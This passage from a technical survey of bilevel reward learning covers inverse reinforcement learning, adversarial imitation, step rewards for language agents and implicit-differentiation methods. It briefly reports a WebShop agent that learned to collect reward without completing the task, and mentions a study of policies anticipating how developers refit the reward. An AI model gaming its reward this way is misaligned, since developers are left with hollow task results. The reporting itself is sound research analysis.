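where $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action and $H$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness. In each round the agent produces trajectories, the discriminator takes a gradient step with those trajectories fixed, and the policy takes a step with $-\log D$ as its reward. If the policy is optimal for the current discriminator, the discriminator's step follows the full gradient. The entropy term has to belong to the shared objective for this to hold. Without it in the outer objective, the policy's optimum would generally not be a flat point of that objective, and the response term would return.

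GAIL worked well on most of nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a humanoid robot, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of demonstration data that Ho and Ermon tried, while supervised copying of the expert's actions never got above 60% of expert performance. Because the policy took only one step per round, these runs did not strictly meet the theorem's condition.

### Inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour

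Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) formulates this as a bilevel problem. The outer level chooses $\phi$ to maximise the probability that the best-response policy would have produced the expert's trajectories. The demonstrations are fixed, but the loss still depends on $\theta$ because it is computed from the policy's probabilities. Since $\phi$ affects this loss only through the policy, the direct term is zero and the response term is the entire gradient.

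This looks like the worst case for a method that ignores the response, but the gradient turns out to be simple. In an environment without randomness, such as WebShop with a fixed instruction, we can treat the whole trajectory as one choice. The formula for the KL-penalised optimum then gives

$$\log p^*_\phi(\tau) = \log p_{\text{ref}}(\tau) + \frac{r_\phi(\tau)}{\beta} - \log Z_\phi.$$

The outer objective $L(\phi)$ is the average of this over the expert's trajectories. The reference term doesn't depend on $\phi$. The normalising constant is $Z_\phi = \sum_\tau p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{r_\phi(\tau)/\beta}$, and differentiating its logarithm gives

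$$\nabla_\phi \log Z_\phi = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_\tau \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{r_\phi(\tau)/\beta}}{Z_\phi}\, \nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p^*_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau)\big].$$

The full gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L(\phi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p^*_\phi}\big[\nabla_\phi r_\phi(\tau)\big]\Big),$$

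the expert's average reward-derivative minus the policy's. Following it raises the reward for what the expert does and lowers it for what the policy does, until the averages agree. The policy's response is already in the formula, through $Z_\phi$: raising one trajectory's score makes that trajectory more likely and every other one less likely. Yet computing the gradient takes only trajectories from both sides and one ordinary derivative of the reward model, with no second derivatives and no Jacobian.

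In the earlier two-action example, A is scored $\phi$, B is scored 0 and $\beta = 1$. If the expert takes A 80% of the time, the gradient is $0.8 - \sigma(\phi)$, because the derivative of the score is 1 for A and 0 for B. The gradient is 0.3 at $\phi = 0$ and reaches zero at $\phi = \log 4 \approx 1.39$, where the policy also takes A 80% of the time.

### Two forms of the same problem

The quantity $\beta \log Z_\phi$ is also the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy can obtain. Multiplying the log-likelihood by $-\beta$ therefore gives, up to a constant,

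$$-\beta L(\phi) = \max_{\pi}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_\phi(\tau)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big\} - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[r_\phi(\tau)],$$

with the divergence taken over whole trajectories. This is a zero-sum game plus a term that contains only the expert's data. Danskin's theorem gives its gradient at once, and it is the gradient above times $-\beta$.

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning and adversarial imitation have the same structure. The likelihood and game forms optimise the same function of $\phi$, apart from sign, scale and a constant, but whether freezing the policy loses any of the gradient depends on which form the loss is in before freezing. The whole gradient is the response term in the likelihood form, so freezing the policy leaves no gradient, whereas in the game form it is the direct term, which freezing leaves intact.

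The equivalence extends to several turns in a random environment. Under the optimal policy, $\beta$ times an action's log-probability relative to the reference policy equals the value of taking that action minus the value of the situation beforehand. When we sum this over an episode and average over the expert's episodes, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus the value at the start. Zeng and colleagues prove the same gradient formula for this setting, with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. They also prove that if the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the likelihood problem is the dual of finding the most random policy that matches the expert's average features. The weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the matching constraints. Ho and Ermon obtain a similar duality for matching how often the expert takes each action in each state.

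This also lets a developer combine demonstrations with preferences without losing the response term. In the joint objective of Li and colleagues, the demonstration part has the gradient above, and the preference part uses fixed comparisons. In their example, two actions are equally good, 100 demonstrations split 50–50, and ten comparisons split 6–4. Joint fitting chooses the first action 50.9% of the time. RLHF, which trains on the demonstrations and then on a reward fitted to the comparisons, chooses it 60% of the time. Neither method omits a response term, so joint fitting's gain comes from weighting the two kinds of data by their amounts.

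### When the policy has not finished training

The results above assume an optimal policy. In the envelope example at $x = 2$, choosing $a = 1.9$ instead of 2 lowers the value by only 0.005, but the estimated derivative is 1.9 instead of 2. A policy with nearly optimal reward can therefore still give a noticeably wrong gradient. *Towards a constructive framework for control theory* (2025) points out that the classical theorem relies on exact optimisers and proves a version for approximate ones.

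Zeng and colleagues analyse this error for an algorithm that alternates one policy step with one reward step. They change the reward slowly enough for the policy to stay close to its best response. With a reward step size proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the total number of rounds, the policy's average distance from its best response and the average squared gradient both shrink at that rate. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the approach to neural-network rewards, again with one policy iteration per reward update, and proves convergence to a globally optimal reward for sufficiently large networks.

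Another remedy is to differentiate through the inner training steps. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) did this for image generation in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, where the outer player is a generator and the inner player is a discriminator that tells generated images from real ones. They call the omitted part of the gradient "the missing gradient term". It is zero if the discriminator takes no steps and tends to zero as the discriminator approaches its optimum, but it can matter in between. On a dataset with 1,000 kinds of image, a generator paired with a small discriminator produced about 31 kinds on average under standard training and 327 when the gradient ran through ten discriminator steps. With a larger discriminator, the average was 628 under standard training, 524 with one step and 817 with ten. Training the discriminator for longer before each generator update does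 not supply the missing term, because the update still treats the discriminator as fixed.

### When the objectives are not opposed

The exemption does not hold for a preference loss on the policy's own trajectories, even if the policy is optimal. The policy's objective depends on how high the scores are, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss depends on the difference between two scores and on the judge's verdict. Two purchases with equally high scores are good for the policy's objective, but their preference loss is 0.69, the same as for two purchases with equally low scores. The best-response policy therefore need not be a stationary point of the preference loss. In the earlier two-action example, which used a squared-error loss that was also not opposed to the policy's objective, the response term was −0.197 at an exact optimum.

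Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, therefore keep the response term when the outer objective is a general function of the reward parameters and the policy. *Self-Tuning Networks* (2019) states that in bilevel problems in general, gradient descent on both levels at once, with each level treating the other as fixed, "often gives incorrect solutions".

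### Learning rewards for reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) starts from a zero-sum game for language models but departs from it in practice. In the game, the reward is chosen to maximise the gap between the expert's average score and the policy's, while the policy minimises that gap. The paper calls this a bilevel problem and says that optimising it directly takes too much compute for LLMs, so it alternates between updating the reward and the policy. By Danskin's theorem, the alternating reward updates would follow the full gradient of the stated game if the policy were optimal for the current reward.

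The reward model, or critic, classifies the tokens of a worked solution as belonging to good or bad reasoning. It can score every token, every fifteenth token, or only the final one. Its good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the policy's own solutions that reach the expert's answer. Its bad examples are the policy's other solutions and expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors. The critic first trains alone for 250 steps. Training then continues for 400 rounds, each with three critic updates and one policy update.

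Fanconi and colleagues tested three small open-weight models on school mathematics (GSM8K), broad multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). The table shows the percentage of correct answers after supervised fine-tuning on the expert's solutions and after training on the learned reward, scored at the final token.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|
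| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 → 85.8 | 48.1 → 48.5 | 65.4 → 67.1 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 → 80.6 | 47.2 → 43.3 | 79.5 → 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 → 90.4 | 53.9 → 55.6 | 67.4 → 68.9 |

The learned reward did better in seven of nine cases. The gains in mathematics are large, but the other four are below two points, and each figure has a 95% confidence interval of about two points either side. Scoring every token was less stable, and Qwen2.5-7B fell to 38.4% on GSM8K. A reward based on checking the final answer beat both methods in all nine cases. After training, using the learned reward to pick the highest-scoring of 16 solutions beat a random pick in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 points.

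The critic's actual loss is not the exact opposite of the policy's objective. When a policy solution reaches the expert's answer, critic training raises its score, which the policy is also trained to do. The response term therefore need not vanish even for an optimal policy, and the experiments do not measure it. Fanconi and colleagues tested the smaller Qwen2.5-3B without this answer-matching rule, which brought the critic closer to only separating expert text from policy text. Accuracy on GSM8K was 31% without the rule and 56% with it. They had introduced the rule because a critic that only separates the two kinds of text tends to learn differences in style. In this test, training produced a much better reward when it moved away from the zero-sum game, where alternating updates have their theoretical guarantee.

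## Why the omission can matter more over many turns

A preference loss on the policy's own trajectories generally has a nonzero response term, which alternating updates leave out. How much this omission matters depends on the task. A long episode can make the term large, because an early action affects what the agent sees and does afterwards.

### Later choices depend on earlier ones

When a language model answers a single prompt, the prompt comes from a user or a dataset, so a new reward model can change the answer but not the prompt. For an agent, the history $h_t$ serves as the prompt at turn $t$, and after the first turn it depends partly on the agent's own earlier actions. If a new reward model changes the agent's search query in WebShop, for example, the agent may have to choose among products that appear in none of the comparisons collected so far.

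To see this in the response term, take a loss on one trajectory at a time. The term is then

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[Q_t(h_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_{\theta^*(\phi)}(a_t\mid h_t)\big],$$

where $Q_t(h_t,a_t)$ is the expected loss on the whole trajectory once the agent has reached $h_t$ and taken $a_t$. If we count a whole answer as one action, a single-turn task contributes one term to this sum. A twenty-turn task contributes twenty, and the term for the opening action includes that action's effect on losses that arise nineteen turns later.

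Long single answers have some of the same problem, since each token affects the tokens after it. But an agent also gets a response from the environment after every action, so an early choice determines which pages, facts or error messages it has to handle later.

### A state at the end of T turns

Suppose an agent chooses A or B at each of $T$ turns, and moves on to the next turn either way. It reaches a certain final state only if it chose A every time. The reward model scores each A as $\phi$ and each B as 0, and the reference policy takes each action half the time. Because the scores simply add up, the KL-penalised best response treats every turn alike and chooses A with probability $p = \sigma(\phi/\beta)$. The agent therefore reaches the final state with probability $p^T$, and

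$$\frac{d}{d\phi}\log p^T = \frac{T(1-p)}{\beta}.$$

This is the relative sensitivity of the reach probability, or the proportional change in $p^T$ per unit change in $\phi$. With $\beta = 1$ and $p = 0.9$, it is 0.1 for one turn and 2.0 for twenty. If $\phi$ rises by 0.1, the reach probability rises by 1% in the one-turn task (from 0.900 to 0.909) and by 21% in the twenty-turn task (from 0.122 to 0.147).

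Suppose the reward model's loss is 1 in the final state and 0 everywhere else. The expected loss is $p^T$, and the response term is $p^T$ times the relative sensitivity. The last column of the table gives the number of episodes needed to estimate that term with a standard error of 10%.

| Turns | Reach probability | Relative sensitivity | Response term | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.1 | 0.090 | 11 |
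| 10 | 0.349 | 1.0 | 0.349 | 187 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 2.0 | 0.243 | 723 |
| 50 | 0.005 | 5.0 | 0.026 | about 19,300 |

The relative sensitivity keeps growing with the number of turns, but the response term itself peaks at nine or ten turns and then shrinks, because the agent hardly ever reaches the state. The direct term shrinks for the same reason, since refitting also weights the losses in this state by $p^T$. Compared with the direct term from the same state, the response term therefore grows in proportion to $T$. (This assumes that the derivative of the loss in that state does not itself grow with $T$. It may do so if the loss depends on the summed scores of all the actions, and then the ratio need not grow.)

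The growth also depends on each step staying equally uncertain as the task gets longer. If an agent reaches the final state half the time, $p$ is 0.5 in the one-turn task and 0.966 in the twenty-turn task, and the relative sensitivity rises only from 0.5 to 0.68. The omission therefore matters most when the agent needs many steps to reach a state and could plausibly go wrong at each one. A long episode alone does not make it serious.

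The same conditions make the response term hard to estimate. Only episodes that reach the final state contribute to the estimate, and with twenty turns, only one in eight does. Estimation is harder in real tasks, where the loss is not zero in the other states. Every episode then contributes its loss times a sum of $T$ log-probability derivatives, and the variance of that sum is $Tp(1-p)/\beta^2$, which is 0.09 for one turn and 1.8 for twenty. Subtracting the average loss removes some of this noise, but including the response term still requires many more episodes in long tasks.

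### A bound that grows with the length of the episode

The bound that Chakraborty and colleagues prove on the effect of unfinished training also grows with the length of the episode. It is Lemma 1 of *PARL*, and for the best-response policy, $\theta^*$, and a policy $\theta^K$ that has had only $K$ training steps, it reads

$$D_{\text{TV}}\big(p_{\theta^*},\,p_{\theta^K}\big) \;\le\; \frac{T L}{2}\,\lVert\theta^*-\theta^K\rVert.$$

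$D_{\text{TV}}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. $L$ limits how fast the action probabilities can change as the policy's parameters change. The proof replaces one policy with the other one turn at a time. Each replacement changes the distribution over trajectories by at most the largest difference between the two policies in any one situation, and there are $T$ replacements.

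The same bound holds for the best responses to two different reward models, because the proof does not require one policy to be a partly trained version of the other. In that case, the bound limits how far a change in the reward can shift the trajectories.

This upper bound allows the shift to grow in proportion to the number of turns, but the shift may grow more slowly. In the twenty-turn example, raising $\phi$ by 0.1 changes the probability of A by 0.0086 at each turn. Adding up these differences gives a bound of 0.17, while the actual total variation distance is 0.05. For long enough episodes, the bound exceeds 1, the largest possible total variation distance, and so gives no information.

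Episode length also affects the accuracy of the full gradient. Another bound in the paper, on the error in the response part when the policy has not finished training, contains the square of the episode length.

### iStar: a reward for every step

Current systems for language-model agents often learn a reward for each step or turn, because a single verdict at the end of an episode gives little indication of which actions helped. *iStar*, the method that Liu and colleagues tested on WebShop, is one of these. Its reward model is a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the score of an action is

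$$r_\phi(h_t,a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(a_t\mid h_t)},$$

where $\theta_{\text{old}}$ is the latest saved version of the policy. Here $\beta$ only scales the reward, and Liu and colleagues set it to 0.05. An action scores above zero if the second model finds it more likely than the policy does. The score of a trajectory is the sum over its actions, and the reward model learns from pairs of trajectories with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

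In WebShop, each of the 200 training steps updates both the reward model and the policy on 128 new episodes, eight for each of 16 instructions. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Liu and colleagues argue that using the current policy's episodes for both models keeps the step rewards "calibrated to the agent's behavior". This deals with stale data but does not supply the missing derivative, because the reward update treats $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$ as a constant.

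The policy, which iStar treats as a constant, generates the pairs and is also the denominator of the score. Following the effect of $\phi$ through the policy would give two terms that iStar drops. One is for the change in which trajectories occur, and the other is for the change in the scores of trajectories that stay the same.

Two features of the system make the size of these terms hard to estimate. First, it has no KL penalty, because the designers wanted the agent to be free to behave very differently from the original language model. Without a penalty there may be no smooth best response to differentiate, and a full-gradient version would probably have to differentiate through the policy's training steps. Second, the policy also trains on an automatic checker's results, weighted equally with the learned step rewards. Those results do not depend on $\phi$, so the reward model probably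 has less influence over future trajectories than it would if it supplied the whole training signal.

The table gives percentage success rates from the first version of the paper, with standard deviations over three runs. VisualSokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can make irreversible mistakes. RLOO is a standard training method that compares each episode with others on the same task. PRIME learns a reward for every token, and GiGPO compares actions taken in identical states, without a learned reward.

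| Method | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO, outcome reward only | 77.4 ± 1.1 | 86.3 ± 0.6 |
| PRIME | 81.5 ± 1.8 | not applicable |
| GiGPO | 84.1 ± 3.9 | 85.9 ± 2.6 |
| RLOO with iStar | 86.5 ± 2.8 | 91.7 ± 1.2 |

The gain over plain RLOO is clear in both environments, but the lead over GiGPO in WebShop is within the spread between runs. iStar learned faster than RLOO, matching its final WebShop score after 105 steps. In hard scenarios on SOTOPIA, a set of simulated social conversations, scores on a ten-point scale rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the model talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. The paper reports these gains as 14% and 48%, but they are differences of 0.14 and 0.48 points.

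Liu and colleagues also changed parts of the method in single runs on WebShop. Success was 76.6% with outcome rewards alone, 82.0% with learned rewards for each token, and 89.1% with learned rewards for each step. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before comparing episodes, instead of comparing the two kinds separately, gave 81.3%. These runs compare how finely to divide the reward and how to combine it with the outcome. Every variant with a learned reward fits it with the policy held fixed.

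### Rewards for turns in a conversation

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to conversations in which the user initially says too little. Its method, ITPO, also uses a second language model as the reward model, but the denominator of the score comes from a fixed reference model. Training pushes the sum of all the token scores in a conversation to predict the final outcome, a number between 0 and 1. The reward for a turn is the sum of its tokens' scores.

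In each round, the policy holds new conversations with a simulated user, the reward model takes one gradient step on them, and the policy then updates on the new turn rewards. The next round starts with an empty dataset. Because the reference model is fixed, the scores do not depend directly on the policy, so the reward update is missing only the derivative for how $\phi$ affects which conversations take place.

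A variant called Norm-ITPO uses the learned scores only to divide the final outcome among the turns, by converting them into positive weights that sum to one. The turn rewards in a conversation therefore add up to the same outcome however $\phi$ changes, a consequence the paper does not discuss. If the policy maximised their total, its best response would not depend on $\phi$, so the response Jacobian $J$ and the response term would both be zero. In practice $\phi$ still matters, because with a method such as RLOO the policy update credits each turn only with its own share. But this design limits how much the reward model can affect the agent, which may make ignoring the response less harmful.

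The main tests used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. The table shows RLOO results for mathematics tutoring (percentage of correct answers), document writing (overlap with a target document) and medical consultation (diagnosis score).

| How the agent gets credit | Tutoring | Writing | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reward for the whole conversation | 29.1 | 37.4 | 65.1 |
| Random split between turns | 30.0 | 37.8 | 63.2 |
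| Split chosen by a language-model judge | 28.9 | 42.3 | 66.8 |
| PRIME, learned reward for each token | 29.8 | 41.0 | 61.4 |
| ITPO | 29.1 | 44.6 | 68.4 |
| Norm-ITPO | 32.5 | 44.8 | 69.2 |

Norm-ITPO did best on all three tasks, and the random split shows that dividing the reward between turns is not enough by itself. The paper's headline gain of 34.4% in tutoring is larger than the gain in accuracy because it measures a combined score that also penalises long answers. More than half of that gain came from cutting the average answer from 1,440 tokens to 620.

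Wang and colleagues also tracked the learned reward's scores on 400 fixed conversations during training and found that the ranking of turns settled early. Human experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations, and Norm-ITPO's scores agreed with 48 of their 64 choices. This is good evidence that alternating updates can learn a sensible reward without becoming unstable. It does not show that the reward is optimal, because a reward can also settle at a suboptimal point.

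The tutoring and writing conversations last at most five turns, and the medical consultations at most six. In the worked example with $p = 0.9$, five turns would give a relative sensitivity of 0.5, a quarter of the value for twenty turns. Good results at this length are therefore weak evidence about tasks with dozens of uncertain steps.

### When a learned step reward stays fixed

In *RSPO*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show what can happen if the reward model never learns from the agent's new trajectories. They trained a reward model to score each step so that an episode's scores added up to its final outcome, then kept that model fixed. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter agent on WebShop with these scores alone, the average learned reward rose steadily, but the success rate rose and then fell because the agent had learned to collect reward without completing the task.

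A loss on a fixed dataset has no response term, so this failure isn't the effect of a missing one, though it is sometimes mistaken for that. It more likely has the same explanation as the Pong runs with only early comparisons, and fresh data might have prevented it even with ordinary alternating updates.

Their remedy is to use the learned reward only to guide exploration. A copy of the agent trains on the step rewards for three updates and collects new episodes. The main agent then trains on actual outcomes, and one eighth of its data comes from the copy's episodes. With GRPO, a training method similar to RLOO, this raised WebShop success from 65.1% to 70.6% over three runs, though the standard deviations were 5.9 and 4.3 points. When the copy trained on outcomes instead of step rewards, success was 64.1%.

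That last comparison is relevant to the response term. Only the copy's reward changed, and the main agent's success rate differed because it learned from different episodes. The spread between runs is too large for certainty, but the result suggests that even three updates on a learned reward can change an agent's trajectories enough to matter. The response term is the derivative of this kind of effect. More training on the step rewards did not help. In a separate set of runs, success was 66.4% with three updates and 61.7% with five or ten, the same as without the method.

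### No test of the response term alone

The gains from iStar and ITPO show that learned step rewards can be useful when developers train them by alternating updates. They don't measure the effect of omitting the response term, because they come from comparisons with outcome-only baselines, which have no learned step reward and therefore no such term to omit. For example, iStar raised WebShop success by nine points over plain RLOO, but we can't tell from that gain whether adding the response term would have raised success further, made no difference or made training less stable.

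Measuring how much the omission matters would require training two agents with the same reward loss, number of episodes and update schedule, and including the response term for only one of them. None of the papers discussed here reports such a comparison for a multi-turn language agent. The nearest evidence comes from simulated robots and Atari games, and the comparison by Yang and colleagues does not isolate the term either.

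## Computing the omitted part by differentiating the policy's optimum

The response term is difficult to compute because one of its factors is the response Jacobian $J$, the rates at which the best-response policy's parameters change with the reward model's parameters. One could estimate these rates by changing each reward parameter slightly and retraining the policy, but a reward model with a billion parameters would need a billion retrainings. *Implicit differentiation* gives all the rates from one trained policy by using the fact that the best response must remain an optimum as the reward changes.

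### Differentiating the condition for an optimum

Let $V(\phi,\theta)$ be the inner objective, which is the policy's average score minus the KL penalty. At the best response the policy gradient is zero:

$$\nabla_\theta V\big(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)\big) = 0.$$

This holds for every $\phi$, so the left-hand side stays at zero when $\phi$ changes. But $\phi$ affects it both by changing the scores and by moving the best response, so these two effects must cancel. By the chain rule,

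$$\nabla^2_{\theta\phi} V + \nabla^2_{\theta\theta} V\, J = 0.$$

The *mixed second derivative*, $\nabla^2_{\theta\phi} V$, is the rate at which the policy gradient changes with the reward parameters while the policy stays put. The *Hessian*, $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} V$, is the rate at which the policy gradient changes as the policy itself moves, and it describes the curvature of the objective. If the Hessian has an inverse, we can solve for the Jacobian:

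$$J = -\big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big]^{-1}\,\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V.$$

A change in the reward pushes the policy off its old optimum, and the curvature determines how far it travels before it settles again. If you tilt a bowl, a marble inside it rolls further when the bowl is shallow. Putting $J$ into the response term gives

$$J^\top \nabla_\theta f = -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V\big)^\top \big[\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\big]^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta f.$$

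Every quantity on the right belongs to one reward model and one policy.

### A check with one parameter

In the earlier two-action example, A scores $\phi$, B scores 0 and $\theta$ is the log-odds of A. With $p = \sigma(\theta)$, the policy gradient works out to

$$\nabla_\theta V = p(1-p)\,(\phi - \beta\theta),$$

which is zero at $\theta = \phi/\beta$. At that point the mixed derivative is $p(1-p)$ and the Hessian is $-\beta p(1-p)$, so the formula gives $J = 1/\beta$. This is correct, because it is the derivative of $\phi/\beta$.

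With $\beta = 1$ and $\phi = 1$, the mixed derivative is 0.197, the Hessian is −0.197 and $J$ is 1. The loss changes with the policy at a rate of −0.197, so the response term is also −0.197, as before.

A weak penalty makes the response larger but also harder to compute accurately. With $\beta = 0.25$, the policy takes A 98.2% of the time and $J$ rises to 4, but $J$ is now the ratio of two small numbers, 0.0177 and 0.0044. If an estimate of the Hessian is off by 0.002, the computed $J$ is either 2.8 or 7.3, depending on the direction of the error. The same error at $\beta = 1$ changes $J$ by about 1%.

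Without a penalty, the policy gradient is $p(1-p)\phi$. When $\phi \neq 0$, this is nonzero at every finite $\theta$, so there is no optimum at which to apply the formula.

### A-PARL

*A-PARL* is the algorithm that Chakraborty and colleagues built on this formula. Each round has four steps:

1. Hold the reward model fixed and take $K$ policy-gradient steps.
2. Collect trajectories from the resulting policy, with the judge's preferences between them.
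3. Estimate the Hessian and the mixed derivative at this policy, and compute $J$ as if the policy were optimal.
4. Add the response term to the direct term and take one gradient step on the reward model.

The estimates in the third step come from the score-function rule. Let $r_t$ be the reward for turn $t$, and let $S_t = \sum_{j\le t}\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(a_j\mid h_j)$ be the sum of the log-probability derivatives up to that turn. Later actions cannot affect $r_t$, so they don't appear in $S_t$. Leaving aside the penalty, which A-PARL's inner problem does not include, and the discount on later rewards, which it does, the policy gradient and the mixed derivative are

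$$\nabla_\theta V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\, S_t\Big], \qquad \nabla^2_{\theta\phi}V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t S_t\,(\nabla_\phi r_t)^\top\Big].$$

Differentiating the policy gradient once more in $\theta$ gives the Hessian:

$$\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\,\big(\nabla_\theta S_t + S_t S_t^\top\big)\Big].$$

The term $\nabla_\theta S_t$ arises because $S_t$ contains $\theta$, and $S_t S_t^\top$ arises because $\theta$ also changes how often each trajectory occurs. The Hessian printed in the paper contains only $\nabla_\theta S_t$, so it treats the trajectories as fixed. This is the mistake the paper attributes to RLHF.

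The error is large enough to change the Hessian's sign. Suppose A scores 1, B scores 0 and the policy takes A with probability 0.25. The correct Hessian is 0.094, but the printed formula gives −0.047. At a probability of 0.731, the correct value is −0.091 and the printed formula gives −0.144. If we add 1 to both scores, which changes neither the preferences nor the best policy, the correct value stays the same but the printed formula gives −0.340. A response term computed with the printed formula would therefore depend on an arbitrary constant in the reward model.

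*Efficient Hypergradient Descent for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Sevriukov, Barabanova et al., 2026) derives the Hessian with both terms. Substituting it into A-PARL would correct the algorithm's estimates and probably change only the constants in its convergence proof.

### What it costs for a large model

Suppose the policy and the reward model each have seven billion parameters, a modest size for an LLM.

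| Quantity | Numbers it contains | Storage at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 7 billion | 14 gigabytes |
| Hessian | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 98 million terabytes |
| Mixed second derivative | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 98 million terabytes |
| Hessian times one vector | 7 billion | 14 gigabytes |
| Mixed derivative times one vector | 7 billion | 14 gigabytes |

The Hessian and the mixed derivative are both too large to store, and the Hessian is too large to invert, but the response term requires only their products with vectors. We first compute $\nabla_\theta f$, then solve $\nabla^2_{\theta\theta}V\, v = \nabla_\theta f$ for the vector $v$, and then multiply the mixed derivative by $v$.

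For the last multiplication, we compute the scalar $b_t = S_t^\top v$ for each turn, then differentiate $\sum_t r_t b_t$ with respect to $\phi$ while holding the $b_t$ fixed. The differentiation takes only one ordinary backward pass through the reward model.

Solving for $v$ is harder. An iterative solver starts with a guess and improves it by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. Each product takes a few times as much computation as a policy gradient, and the solver may need many of them, especially if the objective curves sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others.

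Each of the $K$ policy steps also needs new episodes. In the convergence proof for A-PARL, $K$ increases by one every round, so 200 reward updates would take 20,100 policy steps. At the 128 episodes per step that iStar used on WebShop, that is about 2.6 million episodes, compared with 25,600 in iStar's training run.

Language-model researchers have so far avoided the exact calculation. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) study the reverse problem, in which the policy anticipates how developers will refit the reward model. The formula is the same with the roles exchanged, so the matrix to invert is the Hessian of the reward model's loss. They call inverting it computationally prohibitive and use an approximation based on first derivatives, even though their language model, Llama-3.2-1B, has only about a billion parameters.

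### Replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix

Sevriukov and colleagues reduce the cost for inverse reinforcement learning, where the policy's objective includes a bonus for randomness, weighted by $\alpha$. They prove that at an exact optimum the Hessian of $V$ equals $-\alpha F$, where $F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*. For a trajectory with no discounting,

$$F = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t g_t\, g_t^\top\Big], \qquad g_t = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t).$$

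This matrix describes how fast the action probabilities change as the policy's parameters change, and computing it takes only first derivatives. The same identity holds with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = \alpha$, because we can count the reference policy's log-probability as part of the reward. In the two-action example with $\beta = 1$ and $\phi = 1$, $F$ is $p(1-p) = 0.197$ and the Hessian is −0.197, consistent with the identity.

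The identity is exact only at the optimum. In addition, a Fisher matrix estimated from episodes has no inverse when the policy has far more parameters than the episodes have actions, because each action contributes only one vector $g_t$. If we treat a whole message or click as one action, 128 episodes of 20 turns supply at most 2,560 vectors, so the estimated matrix for a seven-billion-parameter policy has zero curvature in nearly all directions. The usual remedy is *damping*, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction.

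Choosing $\lambda$ is difficult because too small a value makes the calculation unstable, while too large a value outweighs the curvature that the calculation is meant to use. Among the six values that Sevriukov and colleagues tried, the outer loss was 206 at $\lambda = 0.01$, 428 at 0.1, 185 at 1 and 502 at 10, where the spread was 410. These results are too erratic to give much guidance for a new task.

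To save memory, they also replaced the Fisher matrix with a running summary, or *sketch*, of $m$ vectors. This reduced peak memory by up to 24% on LQR, a task in which the agent steers a simple linear system to minimize a penalty. For a seven-billion-parameter policy, a sketch with $m = 64$ would still take up about 900 gigabytes, though a large computing cluster could hold that.

The sketch reduced running time much less. On LQR, one reward update took 1,038 seconds with the full Fisher matrix and 996 seconds with a sketch of 32 vectors. The alternating method from Zeng and colleagues (2022) took 54 seconds. The implicit method is probably slower because it trains the policy close to its optimum before every reward update, while the alternating method takes one policy step.

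After 24 hours of training with each method, Sevriukov and colleagues trained new policies from scratch on the learned rewards. On LQR, these policies scored −25.4 with the alternating method, −28.6 with the sketched method and −36.8 with the full Fisher matrix, compared with −23.2 for the expert and about −10,800 for a random policy. Although the sketched method led to a lower policy score than the alternating method, its reward ranked LQR trajectories more accurately, with a rank correlation of 0.97 against 0.91. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, every method reached the maximum score of 500.

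The two methods should give similar results here because, in this form of inverse reinforcement learning, the alternating method already follows the full gradient when the policy is optimal. The experiment therefore mostly compares how efficiently they compute the same gradient.

### What the convergence guarantee assumes

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that A-PARL converges at a rate of $O(1/T)$, where $T$ is the number of reward updates and not the number of turns. That is, for some constant $C$,

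$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert\nabla\Phi(\phi_t)\big\rVert^2 \le \frac{C}{T}.$$

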